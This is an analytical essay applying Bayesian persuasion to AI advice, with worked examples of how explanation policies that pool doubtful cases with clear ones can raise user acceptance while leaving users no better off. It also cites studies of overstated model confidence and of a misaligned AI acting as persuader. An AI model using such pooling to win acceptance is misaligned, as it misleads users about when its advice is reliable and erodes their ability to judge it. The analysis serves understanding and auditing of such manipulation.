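# AI explanations designed to win acceptance: showing doubtful and clear cases in the same way

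## The prosecutor-and-judge example applied to AI advice

An AI adviser recommends something to a person, who either accepts the recommendation or relies on her own judgment. A medical system may suggest a biopsy, or a coding assistant may suggest the next few lines of a program. The advice usually comes with an explanation. Whoever chooses that explanation (the *designer*) often gains when the person who sees it (the *user*) accepts the advice. Can the designer raise acceptance through the choice of explanations alone, even when the user is fully rational and knows what the designer wants?

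In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved that a designer's attempt to win a user's acceptance can succeed even when she is rational and knows the designer's aim, though one would expect her to discount whatever she sees until the attempt stops working. The theory named after their paper concerns a sender who influences a receiver's decision by choosing in advance what information she will get.

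Some companies track how often users accept AI suggestions. GitHub does this for its coding assistant, Copilot, and its documentation describes a rising acceptance rate, alongside steady use, as a sign of growing trust and value. Tracking the rate is very different from designing explanations to raise it. Still, Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, set in a courtroom, shows how such a rate could double without the underlying suggestions getting any better.

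### The prosecutor's best investigation

A prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The prosecutor and judge both know that three defendants in ten are guilty, so the judge's *prior* probability of guilt, before she sees any evidence about a defendant, is 0.3. She scores 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

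The prosecutor's only tool is the investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome truthfully, but he can choose an investigation that sometimes fails to distinguish the innocent from the guilty.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since the probability of guilt is 0.3 and she needs at least one half to convict. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 40. The judge knows how the investigation works. Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict them all. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows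 that 70% are innocent.

She reasons by Bayes' rule, which turns a prior into a *posterior*, her belief after seeing the evidence. The posterior is the share of guilty defendants among all the cases that would have produced this evidence. For the result "guilty", that share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. For the result "innocent", it is 0, because no guilty defendant gets that result.

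It helps to see what happens when the prosecutor includes fewer innocent defendants, or more.

| Share of innocent defendants with the result "guilty" | "Guilty" results per 100 defendants | Posterior after "guilty" | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full information) | 30 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 1/7 | 40 | 0.75 | 40 |
| 2/7 | 50 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 3/7 | 60 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 70 | 0.43 | 0 |
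| All (no information) | 100 | 0.30 | 0 |

Each innocent defendant the prosecutor adds to the "guilty" group produces another conviction, until the group includes three sevenths of the innocent. The judge becomes less certain of guilt as the group grows, but up to that point she is still certain enough to convict. Past three sevenths, she stops believing the result and acquits the whole group, including the guilty defendants. At the prosecutor's optimum of exactly three sevenths, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. A prosecutor who doubted this could stop slightly short of three sevenths and lose almost no convictions.

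The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. If she acquits everyone without looking at any evidence, 70 of her 100 verdicts are correct. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, she rightly convicts 30 defendants and rightly acquits 40, which is again 70. With full information, all 100 would be correct. She is no worse off than with no investigation, and the same is true of rational receivers generally, since they can always ignore what they see. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, their limited rationality may be a cause.

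### Why fixed average beliefs still leave room for persuasion

The judge's posteriors average out to her prior. She puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The average always equals the prior because an investigation sorts defendants into groups without changing who is guilty. However the prosecutor draws the groups, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty.

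*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the rule with a case of people breaking it. In 1631, Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how accusers took both a prisoner's fear and her lack of fear as proof of guilt. If lack of fear is evidence of guilt, fear must be evidence against it. Likewise, if one explanation of an AI's advice would make a rational user more confident, some other possible explanation, or the lack of one, must make her less confident.

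So no plan can raise a rational person's belief on average. But the prosecutor only needs convictions, and the judge convicts whenever her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. She would have acquitted at 0.3, so lowering her belief to 0 in 40% of cases loses him no convictions, and it allows her belief to rise to 0.5 in the other 60%. If she were instead setting a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same under every investigation, and he would gain nothing by choosing between them.

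Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a commercial example. A car salesman might tell certain kinds of buyer that a model is not for them. He would not have sold to those buyers anyway, and his candour earns him enough credibility to make the remaining customers just willing to buy.

### From the courtroom to the AI adviser

Each part of the example has a counterpart in AI advice.

| Courtroom | AI advice |
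|---|---|
| Prosecutor, who wants convictions | Designer, who wants acceptance |
| Judge | User |
| The defendant is guilty | The recommendation is right |
| Convict or acquit | Accept the advice or fall back on her own judgment |
| Prior probability of guilt (0.3) | How often the AI's recommendations are right overall |
| Lowest probability at which the judge convicts (0.5) | Acceptance threshold |
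| Investigation | Explanation policy |
| The result "guilty" | The convincing explanation |

The example does not fit AI advice exactly, because a perfect investigation settles whether a defendant is guilty, whereas an AI system can rarely be certain that its recommendation is right. At best it has a *confidence*, the true probability that its recommendation in a given case is right. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model still applies, because they allow the unknown fact to be the most informative result the sender could produce. The sender then chooses how much of that result to obscure. For an AI adviser, the unknown fact is therefore its confidence. An *explanation policy* sets which explanation the user sees at each level of confidence, and the most open policy, *full disclosure*, reveals the confidence in every case.

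There is decent evidence that real systems have at least a rough measure of confidence that their users cannot see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probabilities that language models assigned to their own answers with the judgments of people who saw only the models' text. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Those models, which included GPT-3.5, are now old. More recently, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained small classifiers on the internal activations of a forecasting model. The classifiers' estimates were much better *calibrated* than the model's stated confidence, meaning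 that the probabilities were closer to how often the forecasts turned out right. The activations therefore contained information that the stated confidence did not convey, though extracting it required training a separate tool.

The confidence shown to users can vary little between doubtful and clear cases. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an audit in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 out of 100 on a chart-reading quiz, though they got 97% and 84% of the answers right, respectively. Sánchez works for a vendor, Toryx. The figures are not evidence that anyone arranged this to win acceptance, but a user who sees only "98" cannot tell from it whether an answer is doubtful or clear, much like the judge who sees only "guilty".

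### When the user should accept

Like the judge's cut-off of 0.5, the user's cut-off follows from her payoffs. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) calculated it for a user who can either accept a recommendation without effort or put effort into doing the task herself. Suppose that a correct decision earns her 1 point and a mistake loses her 1, that she gets 90% of cases right on her own, and that working through a case takes effort worth 0.2 points. Doing the task herself is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. Accepting advice that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.8 − 0.2, which is also 0.6. Her *acceptance threshold*, the probability of the advice being right above which she does better by accepting it, is therefore 0.80. She will accept advice that is somewhat less reliable than she is because doing so saves her effort.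 If a mistake lost her 3 points, the threshold would rise to 0.85.

Bansal and colleagues assume that the user sees the AI's confidence and can trust it. Without that assumption, the designer can use explanations to influence whether the user accepts the AI's advice. In a *clear case*, the AI's confidence is above the acceptance threshold, and in a *doubtful case*, it is below. *Pooling* means showing the same explanation in cases that differ in confidence, so that the user cannot tell them apart. The prosecutor pools 30 innocent defendants with the 30 guilty ones.

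As a running example, suppose an AI adviser makes 100 recommendations. Its confidence is 0.95 in 40 clear cases and 0.60 in 60 doubtful ones, so 38 of the clear recommendations and 36 of the doubtful ones are right, 74 in all. The user's threshold for accepting a recommendation is 0.80. If she cannot tell the cases apart, she rejects everything because 0.74 is below her threshold, just as the judge acquits everyone when the probability of guilt is 0.3. Under full disclosure she accepts the 40 clear cases. The designer wants her to accept more, and can achieve this by pooling some doubtful cases with the clear ones, since each clear case is 0.15 above the threshold. The prosecutor had more room to do this. A guilty defendant is 0.5 above the judge's cut-off and an innocent one is 0.5 below, so each guilty defendant can offset exactly one innocent one. A doubtful case is 0.20 below the user's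 threshold, so a single clear case cannot fully offset it.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation, in this setting, is anything the user sees along with the recommendation, such as a written reason, a highlighted patch of a scan, a similar past case, or a "high confidence" label. Giving no reasons is also a policy, and in the model in *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), an uninterpretable AI can be more persuasive than an interpretable one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats explanations as signals whose value lies in the decisions they improve. To a rational user, an explanation matters only as evidence of whether the advice is right. Fluent prose should increase her trust in a recommendation only if right recommendations come with fluent prose more often than wrong ones do.

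Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the AI's inputs and its prediction adds nothing for an ideally rational user who already has both, because she could have worked it out herself. Pooling therefore works only if the user has less information than the AI system or cannot make full use of what she has. A doctor who could judge the confidence from the scan would make the same decision whichever explanation the designer picked.

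Pooling doubtful and clear cases does not require any false statements. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study algorithms that highlight a few real features of a case for a person to look at. Their main model assumes that the designer and user want the same thing. They note that if the two wanted different things, the designer would deceive mainly by not highlighting what matters most, and they compare this to Bayesian persuasion.

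### A rational user and a committed designer

The result rests on two assumptions, both open to doubt. The first is that the user is rational in a demanding sense, meaning that she knows the explanation policy and asks in which other cases she would have seen the same explanation. Guo and Spiess call this user *sophisticated*. A *naive* user takes the highlighted features at face value without asking why the algorithm chose them. A sophisticated hiring manager who reads a summary of an application also reacts to what the summary leaves out. This kind of rationality protects the user. A naive judge, who believed every report of "guilty", would go on convicting even if the prosecutor reported four sevenths of the innocent as guilty, or all of them, so the prosecutor would have no reason to stop at three sevenths.

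The other assumption is *commitment*: the designer can fix the explanation policy in advance, and the user knows that the designer will follow it in every case. The prosecutor is committed because the law makes him report whatever he finds. If he were free to announce "guilty" regardless, he always would, the judge would expect it, and her belief would stay at 0.3. A designer faces the same temptation whenever the policy assigns a doubtful case the weaker explanation, because the convincing one would win one more acceptance. If a user suspects such switching in every doubtful case, her belief returns to 0.74 and she accepts nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong. They also show that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as a sender in any other communication game. Their result is therefore an upper limit on what a designer can gain from rational users,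 and a designer who cannot commit may gain much less.

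## How many doubtful cases can share the convincing explanation

In the running example, the designer wants to show the convincing explanation in as many of the 60 doubtful cases as the user will tolerate. Simple algebra gives this number for a rational user and a committed designer.

### Deriving the limit

A designer needs only two explanations, however many are available. Suppose ten explanations all lead the user to accept. The designer could replace them with one and the user would still accept, because if the group of cases behind each explanation meets her threshold, so does the combined group. The explanations that lead her to reject can be merged in the same way. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, a sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. Here the user can only accept or reject, so one convincing explanation and one weak one are enough.

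Let *a* be the share of cases that are clear, with confidence *h*. The rest are doubtful, with confidence *l*, and the acceptance threshold *t* lies between the two. The designer shows the convincing explanation in every clear case and in a share *q* of the doubtful ones. The user accepts if recommendations with that explanation are right often enough:

(ah + (1 − a)ql) / (a + (1 − a)q) ≥ t

The top of the fraction counts the right recommendations that come with the convincing explanation, and the bottom counts all of them. Rearranging gives

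a(h − t) ≥ (1 − a)q(t − l)

On the left is the total amount by which the clear cases exceed the threshold. On the right is the total amount by which the pooled doubtful cases fall short of it. The designer raises *q* until the two sides are equal, or until there are no doubtful cases left to add. The largest share is therefore

q* = min(1, a(h − t) / ((1 − a)(t − l)))

For the prosecutor, a = 0.3, h = 1, l = 0 and t = 0.5, so q* = 0.15 / 0.35 = 3/7, as before.

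The formula also works when a mistake loses more than a correct decision earns. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, describe a government that wants a firm to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing earns the firm *x* (less than 1) if the project is good and loses it 1 if the project is bad. If the firm must do at least as well by following the government's recommendation as by ignoring it, they find that the government can recommend investing in every good project and in a share *x* of the bad ones. The firm breaks even when the probability of a good project is 1/(1 + x). Using this value for *t*, with a = 0.5, h = 1 and l = 0, the formula gives the same share, q* = x.

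In the running example, q* = (0.4 × 0.15) / (0.6 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5, so the designer can show the convincing explanation in all 40 clear cases and 30 of the 60 doubtful ones. Of those 70 recommendations, 38 + 18 = 56 are right. That is exactly 80%, so the user accepts all 70, compared with 40 under full disclosure.

The designer has to choose the 30 doubtful cases in a way the user cannot detect, for instance at random. *Explainable Information Design* (2025) points out that it is unclear how anyone could credibly commit to randomising in practice.

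### What the user gets

The earlier threshold calculation assumed that the user had to put effort into doing the task herself. For a simpler case, suppose she finds the task effortless and cares only about being right. She gets 80% of cases right on her own, and does equally well on clear and doubtful ones. Her threshold is then her own success rate, so she should follow the AI once its chance of being right reaches 80%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) uses the same rule.

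| Policy | Accepted per 100 | Right among those accepted | Right among those she decides herself | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 0 | 80 of 100 | 80 |
| Full disclosure | 40 | 38 | 48 of 60 | 86 |
| Designer's best policy | 70 | 56 | 24 of 30 | 80 |

With full disclosure, the AI raises her success rate from 0.80 to 0.86. Under the designer's best policy, pooling eliminates that gain, and her success rate stays at 0.80.

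In the formula, a(h − t) is her gain from accepting the clear cases. With 40 cases at 0.15 each, she makes 6 more right decisions per 100. Each doubtful case she accepts reduces that gain by 0.20, so the designer keeps adding doubtful cases until the gain is gone, which takes 30 cases.

Improving the AI doesn't help her either. If its confidence in clear cases rose from 0.95 to 0.99, full disclosure would bring her success rate to 87.6%. But the designer could then pool 38 doubtful cases with the clear ones, up from 30. Acceptance would rise to 78%, and she would still be right 80% of the time.

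Li and Steyvers call the ability of an AI's confidence scores to separate its right answers from its wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*. They show that a less accurate AI can help a person more than a more accurate one if its sensitivity is higher. In the running example, under full disclosure, the AI is right only 74% of the time, less often than the user, yet it brings her accuracy to 86%. An AI that was right 85% of the time but gave no sign of when it was right would bring her accuracy only to 85%. Pooling removes some of the separation that makes the weaker AI useful.

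The same policy can lower accuracy for a user who finds the task laborious. The user from the earlier calculation is right 90% of the time on her own but spends effort worth 0.2 points on each case, so her threshold is also 0.80. Under the designer's best policy she gets 56 + 27 = 83 cases right, against 90 on her own. The 7 extra mistakes lose her 14 points, since each turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, but accepting 70 recommendations without checking them spares her effort worth 14 points, so she again breaks even. The fact that people make more mistakes with an AI adviser than without one therefore doesn't prove that anyone has fooled them.

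*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a misaligned AI that acts as the sender itself. A user has to guess the answers to several yes-or-no questions, and the AI, which knows the answers, wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are independent, she does no better than guessing from the prior alone. If the answers are correlated, one message can bear on several questions at once, and the AI may be unable to maximize the "yes" guesses on every question. She may then benefit from the AI's messages, but her score never rises by more than half the distance between her score without the AI and a perfect score. That caps her score at 1.5 times what she would get without the AI. In the best case the paper constructs, she gets about 1.26 times that score.

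All this assumes a single designer. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) study a receiver who sees the policies of two or more senders and then chooses which one to hear. If each sender thinks there is even a small chance that another shares the receiver's preferences, the receiver learns everything she needs. A sender she would otherwise pass over can win her by copying the favourite's policy and improving on it. If the senders are certain to share the same preferences, competition doesn't help her. Two AI companies that both want as much acceptance as possible may be closer to this last case, unless acceptance of a rival's advice is worth nothing to them.

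### Users with other thresholds

Suppose the user gets only 70% of cases right on her own, so her threshold is 0.70. The formula inside the minimum gives (0.4 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.10), or about 1.67, so q* = 1 and the designer can show the convincing explanation in every case. She then accepts every answer and is right 74% of the time. She keeps this gain over deciding alone only because the designer has no more doubtful cases to add. Under full disclosure she would be right 80% of the time. Out of every 100 cases, she would get 38 right by accepting the AI's answers in the 40 clear cases and 42 right by deciding the other 60 herself.

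The table gives the results for other users, each of whom has a threshold equal to her own success rate.

| Threshold | Share of doubtful cases pooled | Acceptance under the designer's best policy | User's success rate under that policy | User's success rate under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | All | 100% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.74 | All | 100% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 1/2 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
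| 0.85 | 4/15 | 56% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 1/9 | 47% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | None | 40% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The user who is easiest to persuade learns the least. At a threshold of 0.80, the user can still identify 30 doubtful cases from the weak explanation, but at 0.70 the user cannot tell any case from any other. Kamenica and Gentzkow note more generally that bringing the receiver's preferences closer to the sender's can lead the sender to reveal less, because less information is then enough to persuade the receiver.

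A person's threshold can also differ from her success rate for reasons unrelated to effort. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's assessment would influence who got more work. When the evaluator saw only their accuracy, they switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, they did so in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. We could model being seen to rely on AI as a penalty for accepting, which raises the threshold. If that penalty were equivalent to losing 0.05 of a right answer, the threshold in the running example would rise from 0.80 to 0.85, and the most acceptance the designer could get would fall from 70% to 56%.

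### The same result as a picture

Kamenica and Gentzkow also solve the problem geometrically. In the running example, the horizontal axis shows the user's belief that a recommendation is right, from 0.60 when she knows that a case is doubtful to 0.95 when she knows that it is clear. The vertical axis shows the probability that she accepts the recommendation. The graph is a step, with height 0 for beliefs below 0.80 and height 1 from 0.80 upwards. If she sees no explanation, her belief is 0.74, so the height is 0.

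A policy with two explanations splits that belief into a lower one and a higher one, whose weighted average is still 0.74. If we mark both on the graph and join them with a straight line, the line's height at 0.74 is the overall acceptance rate, because the line averages the two heights with the same weights as the two beliefs.

Under full disclosure, a line joins the point at 0.60 on the floor to the point at 0.95 on top of the step. At 0.74, the line's height is 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40. Adding doubtful cases to the convincing group moves the line's right-hand end left along the top of the step, which makes the line steeper and raises its height at 0.74. When the end reaches the edge of the step at 0.80, that height is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70. If the end moves any further left, it falls to the floor.

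The *concave closure* is a curve showing the most the designer can achieve from each starting belief. It is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never passes below the graph, like a string pulled tight over the step. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 at 0.60 to 1 at 0.80, then stays flat. For the judge it rises from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at 0.5, so its height at her prior of 0.3 is 0.6. A designer can improve on giving no information wherever the closure lies above the graph.

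The left-hand end of the line has to be a belief that some explanation could produce. If the line started at 0 instead of 0.60, its height above 0.74 would be 0.925, but the designer cannot get 92.5% acceptance because there is no group of cases in which the AI was sure to be wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly warn that when there are many possible states and the picture shows only their average, the closure may overstate what the sender can achieve.

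### Two properties of the best policy

Whenever the designer gains from persuasion in this setting, the user, like the judge, is indifferent between accepting and not accepting when she accepts. If she strictly preferred to accept, the designer could add a few more doubtful cases to the convincing group and she would still accept. The user with a threshold of 0.70 does strictly prefer to accept, but she would have accepted everything without persuasion, so the designer gains nothing by persuading her.

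The best policy is fragile because it leaves the user indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If the designer pools 30 doubtful cases and the user's threshold is actually 0.81, she rejects all 70 recommendations, including the 40 clear ones. Pooling 25 doubtful cases instead gives up 5 acceptances, but the convincing explanation is then right 81.5% of the time, and she accepts. A designer who faces users with different thresholds has to weigh this risk across all of them. The user's indifference also makes a second opinion valuable. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little extra information would help a judge who has just seen the result "guilty", and it would also help a user who sees the convincing explanation.

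The other property is that the user never rejects a case she would have wanted to accept. Suppose the designer showed the weak explanation in one clear case. Moving that case to the convincing group would win one acceptance directly. It would also add 0.15 to the group's margin over the threshold, enough to cover three quarters of another doubtful case. The designer would gain 1.75 acceptances per clear case moved, and would therefore show the convincing explanation in every clear case. For the same reason, no guilty defendant goes free in the courtroom example.

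A weak explanation therefore always tells the user that a case is doubtful, though the recommendation may still be right. Of the 30 recommendations that she rejects in the running example, 18 are right, but she would get 24 right by relying on her own judgment. The convincing explanation is a much less reliable sign that a case is clear, because 30 of the 70 cases that come with it are doubtful. An auditor who checked only the rejected cases would find nothing wrong with the policy.

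### When pooling gains the designer nothing

Pooling cannot help if the AI has no clear cases, because no mixture of cases can then reach the threshold and the user rejects everything whatever the explanation. If the clear cases only just reach the threshold, adding any doubtful cases would pull the average below it, so the designer can do no better than full disclosure. If the AI's average confidence across all cases already reaches the threshold, the user accepts everything without an explanation. The designer then gains nothing by explaining, but still has a reason to avoid full disclosure, because it would lead the user to reject the doubtful cases.

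Whether partial pooling helps also depends on how the decision changes with belief, as it did for the judge setting a proportional fine. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist who can pay for a study to influence a politician. The politician sets a policy at the level she expects to be best, so her choice moves smoothly with her belief. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the truly best policy and a fixed one that his employer favours. If the truly best policy has more than half the weight, he does best with a study that reveals everything. If it has less than half, he does best with no study at all. At exactly half, every study is equally good for him. In all three cases, partial pooling is never strictly better than both extremes.

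A designer who shares the cost of mistakes may also prefer full disclosure. Suppose each wrong recommendation the user accepts costs the designer, through refunds or lost customers, as much as *c* acceptances bring in. Doubtful recommendations are wrong 40% of the time, so each one accepted is worth 1 − 0.4*c* to the designer, which is negative when *c* exceeds 2.5. Each clear one accepted is worth 1 − 0.05*c*, which is positive until *c* reaches 20. When *c* is between 2.5 and 20, the designer wants the user to accept the clear recommendations and reject the doubtful ones, which is what the user does under full disclosure.

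## Confidence on a scale and users who differ

The running example has two levels of confidence and one kind of user. In real AI systems, confidence varies over a range and users have different thresholds. A range of confidence makes the designer's best policy simpler, but a mix of users can make it more complicated.

### Pooling everything above a cut-off

Suppose the AI's confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and the user's threshold is 0.85. Of every 100 cases, 30 are clear, so full disclosure gets 30% acceptance. The designer does best by picking a cut-off *c* and showing the convincing explanation in every case above it. The average confidence of those cases is (c + 1)/2. The user accepts if that average is at least 0.85, so the lowest cut-off that works is 0.70. Since 60 of the 100 cases lie above 0.70, acceptance doubles to 60%.

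*The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) gives an example with the same structure. An online shop promotes a product whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the customer gains from buying only if the quality is above 3/4. The shop does best by revealing only whether the quality is above 1/2, which doubles its sales from 25% to 50%.

The cut-off works because the least doubtful cases fall least below the threshold, so the designer can add more of them. The 30 clear cases exceed the threshold by 0.075 on average, or 2.25 in total. A doubtful case at 0.84 uses up 0.01 of that total, and one at 0.50 uses up 0.35. A designer who starts just below the threshold and works downwards can add 30 doubtful cases before the total runs out. Picking doubtful cases at random would allow about 13, for 43% acceptance, and starting with the most doubtful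 would allow about 7.

The designer no longer needs the random draw of the running example, because a cut-off can separate any two cases. Guo and Shmaya point out that this requires that no single confidence level account for a sizeable share of the cases. If an AI system's confidence came only in steps of 0.05, the designer might still have to draw at random among the cases at one level. Where a plain cut-off is enough, outsiders can check it against the records more easily than a random draw, so it requires less commitment from the designer.

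A user who gets 85% of cases right on her own still gains nothing from the designer's policy. Full disclosure would raise her success rate to 87.25%.

The rule of starting with the least doubtful cases assumes that every acceptance is worth the same to the designer. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) studies a sender who profits more from some acceptances than from others. The sender typically does best by pooling "switches", which are profitable but less relevant to the receiver, with "baits", which are more relevant but less profitable. An AI shopping assistant that earned commission on some products would have a reason to do this. The designer then does best to choose doubtful cases by their profit per unit of shortfall. With a threshold of 0.85, a doubtful case at 0.60 that earns three times the usual profit is a better addition than an ordinary one at 0.75, because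 it brings 3 times the profit for 2.5 times the shortfall.

### Two groups of users, one set of explanations

Now suppose that half the users are lenient, with a threshold of 0.80, and half are strict, with a threshold of 0.90. Everyone sees the same explanations, and confidence is still spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.

The designer could aim at the lenient users by pooling everything above 0.60, where confidence averages 0.80. Lenient users would accept 80% of cases and strict users none, so average acceptance would be 40%. Pooling everything above 0.80 would persuade both groups, but only in 40% of cases. The designer could also use two grades of explanation, an upper one that persuades everyone and a lower one that persuades only lenient users. If each grade covers a single interval of the scale, average acceptance still cannot exceed 40%.

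A different pair of grades reaches 45%. The upper grade covers confidence from 0.825 to 0.975. The lower grade covers 0.70 to 0.825 and also the surest cases, from 0.975 to 1.

| Grade | Confidence | Cases per 100 | Average confidence | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.825 to 0.975 | 30 | 0.90 | Everyone |
| Lower | 0.70 to 0.825 | 25 | 0.7625 | |
| Lower | 0.975 to 1 | 5 | 0.9875 | |
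| Lower, combined | | 30 | 0.80 | Lenient users |

All users accept the 30 cases in the upper grade, and half of them accept the 30 in the lower grade, so the average number of accepted cases is 30 + 15 = 45.

The 60 cases above 0.70 show why the surest cases help. If the top 30 form the upper grade, that grade averages 0.925, which is more than strict users need, and the lower grade averages 0.775, which is too little for lenient users. The designer can fix this by moving the five surest cases down and the five between 0.825 and 0.85 up, which brings the averages to exactly 0.90 and 0.80. Other swaps would also work, but they would have to involve more cases. With any of these swaps, the lower grade includes some cases that are surer than some in the upper grade.

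No policy can do better than 45%. Suppose the designer uses the convincing explanations in the *n* surest cases out of 100, with *p* of them in the upper grade. Their average confidence is 1 − n/400. Giving the upper grade an average of 0.90 and the lower grade an average of 0.80 requires

0.90p + 0.80(n − p) = n(1 − n/400)

so p = 2n − n²/40. Average acceptance is (n + p)/2 = 1.5n − n²/80, which is highest at n = 60, where it equals 45.

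With a single kind of user, the designer's best policy never led the user to reject a case she would have wanted to accept, but here strict users reject the whole lower grade, including five cases in which the AI is right almost 99% of the time. Lenient users do somewhat better. If they get 80% of cases right on their own, the upper grade brings them to 83%, compared with 84% under full disclosure.

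A designer who could identify each user's group would pool above 0.60 for lenient users and above 0.80 for strict ones, for an average of 60%. Asking users which group they belong to would not achieve this, because lenient users would say they were strict to get the more reliable explanation. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) prove more generally that tailoring explanations to what users report about themselves does no better than showing everyone the same thing, if users can only accept or reject and have private thresholds unrelated to the facts of the case. To get above 45%, the designer would have to learn users' thresholds in some other way, perhaps from their past behaviour.

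### What simple policies give up

Few designers would want to defend a policy that gives their system's surest advice a weak explanation. *Explainable Information Design* examines how much a designer loses by using only policies that divide the scale into intervals, each with its own message. Its example of a policy too odd to adopt is a school's grading scheme. Students' averages are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The better of two companies hires students whose expected average is at least 80, which is worth 1 to the school. The other hires those between 40 and 80, worth 0.9. The school's best scheme gives an A to students above 77.5 or below 2.5, and a B to everyone else. Students with an A then average exactly 80, and those with a B average exactly 40, so the school gets 0.925. The paper compares this with 0.9 for giving no grades, but a simple scheme, with an A above 80 and a B below,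 already gets 0.92.

The losses can be much larger. The paper proves that the best interval policy always keeps at least half of what the designer could get without the restriction, and that some cases come arbitrarily close to that limit. If the state is evenly distributed, as confidence is here, the best interval policy keeps at least two thirds, provided it may use 50% more messages.

The proof of the one-half guarantee is constructive. An unrestricted optimum divides the scale into stretches and uses at most two messages in each. Where it uses two, the designer can keep the one that contributes more and give it an interval with the same average, which will contain at least as many cases as the message had. In the two-group example, the upper grade contributes 30 points and the lower grade 15. Keeping the upper grade means pooling everything above 0.80, which yields 40%.

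So the restriction loses the designer 5 points out of 45 there, much less than in the paper's worst case. For an evenly spread state, that worst case involves a designer who gains only if the receiver's belief is exactly 1/3 or exactly 2/3. A designer who wants acceptance doesn't need an exact belief, since a user who accepts at 0.80 also accepts at 0.90. With a single known threshold, the designer loses nothing by using interval policies.

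However, the paper proves that finding the best interval policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. An efficient algorithm can still find an interval policy that meets the one-half guarantee up to a small error. *On Monotone Persuasion* (2024) works out the form of the best interval policy for payoffs that curve downwards at both ends of the scale. One possible form pools the lowest cases into one group and the highest into another, and discloses everything in between.

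### Many thresholds

Users' thresholds may be spread over a range instead of falling into two groups. One simple policy is to disclose the confidence below some cut-off and pool everything above it. Kolotilin and colleagues show that this policy is best for the designer, for every distribution of confidence and any fixed weight the designer puts on users' own interests, exactly when the density of thresholds is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm never bends upwards. The bell curve has this property, as do many other distributions with a single peak. A distribution with two separate clusters of users does not, which is why the two-group example needed a more complicated policy.

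A spread of thresholds can remove most of the gain from pooling. Suppose users' thresholds are most common at 0.85 and become steadily rarer on either side, reaching zero at 0.70 and 1. Full disclosure gets 30% acceptance on average, the same as when everyone's threshold was 0.85. The designer's best policy is now to disclose confidence below about 0.77 and pool everything above it. This gets only 33% acceptance, compared with 60% when everyone's threshold was 0.85. If the designer pooled down to 0.70 as before, half the users would reject the pooled cases and average acceptance would be 30%.

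### Leaving a margin for error

A designer who faces one user but is unsure of her threshold has a similar problem. In the running example, acceptance fell from 70% to zero when the threshold was 0.81 instead of 0.80. Planning for 0.81 means pooling about 27 doubtful cases, which gets 66.7% acceptance with either threshold. That is about 3 points below 70%, so planning for 0.81 is worth doing if the chance that her threshold is 0.81 is more than about 1 in 20.

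The designer can also be wrong about what the user believes. Suppose the user thinks that 38% of cases are clear, when the true share is 40%. She then calculates that the convincing explanation is right 79.3% of the time and rejects everything. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, prove that a sender's payoff can generally jump like this when the receiver's prior changes slightly and the policy stays fixed. If the sender adjusts the policy to the new prior, the payoff changes smoothly. Here the designer could pool about 46% of the doubtful cases instead of half and still get 67.6% acceptance.

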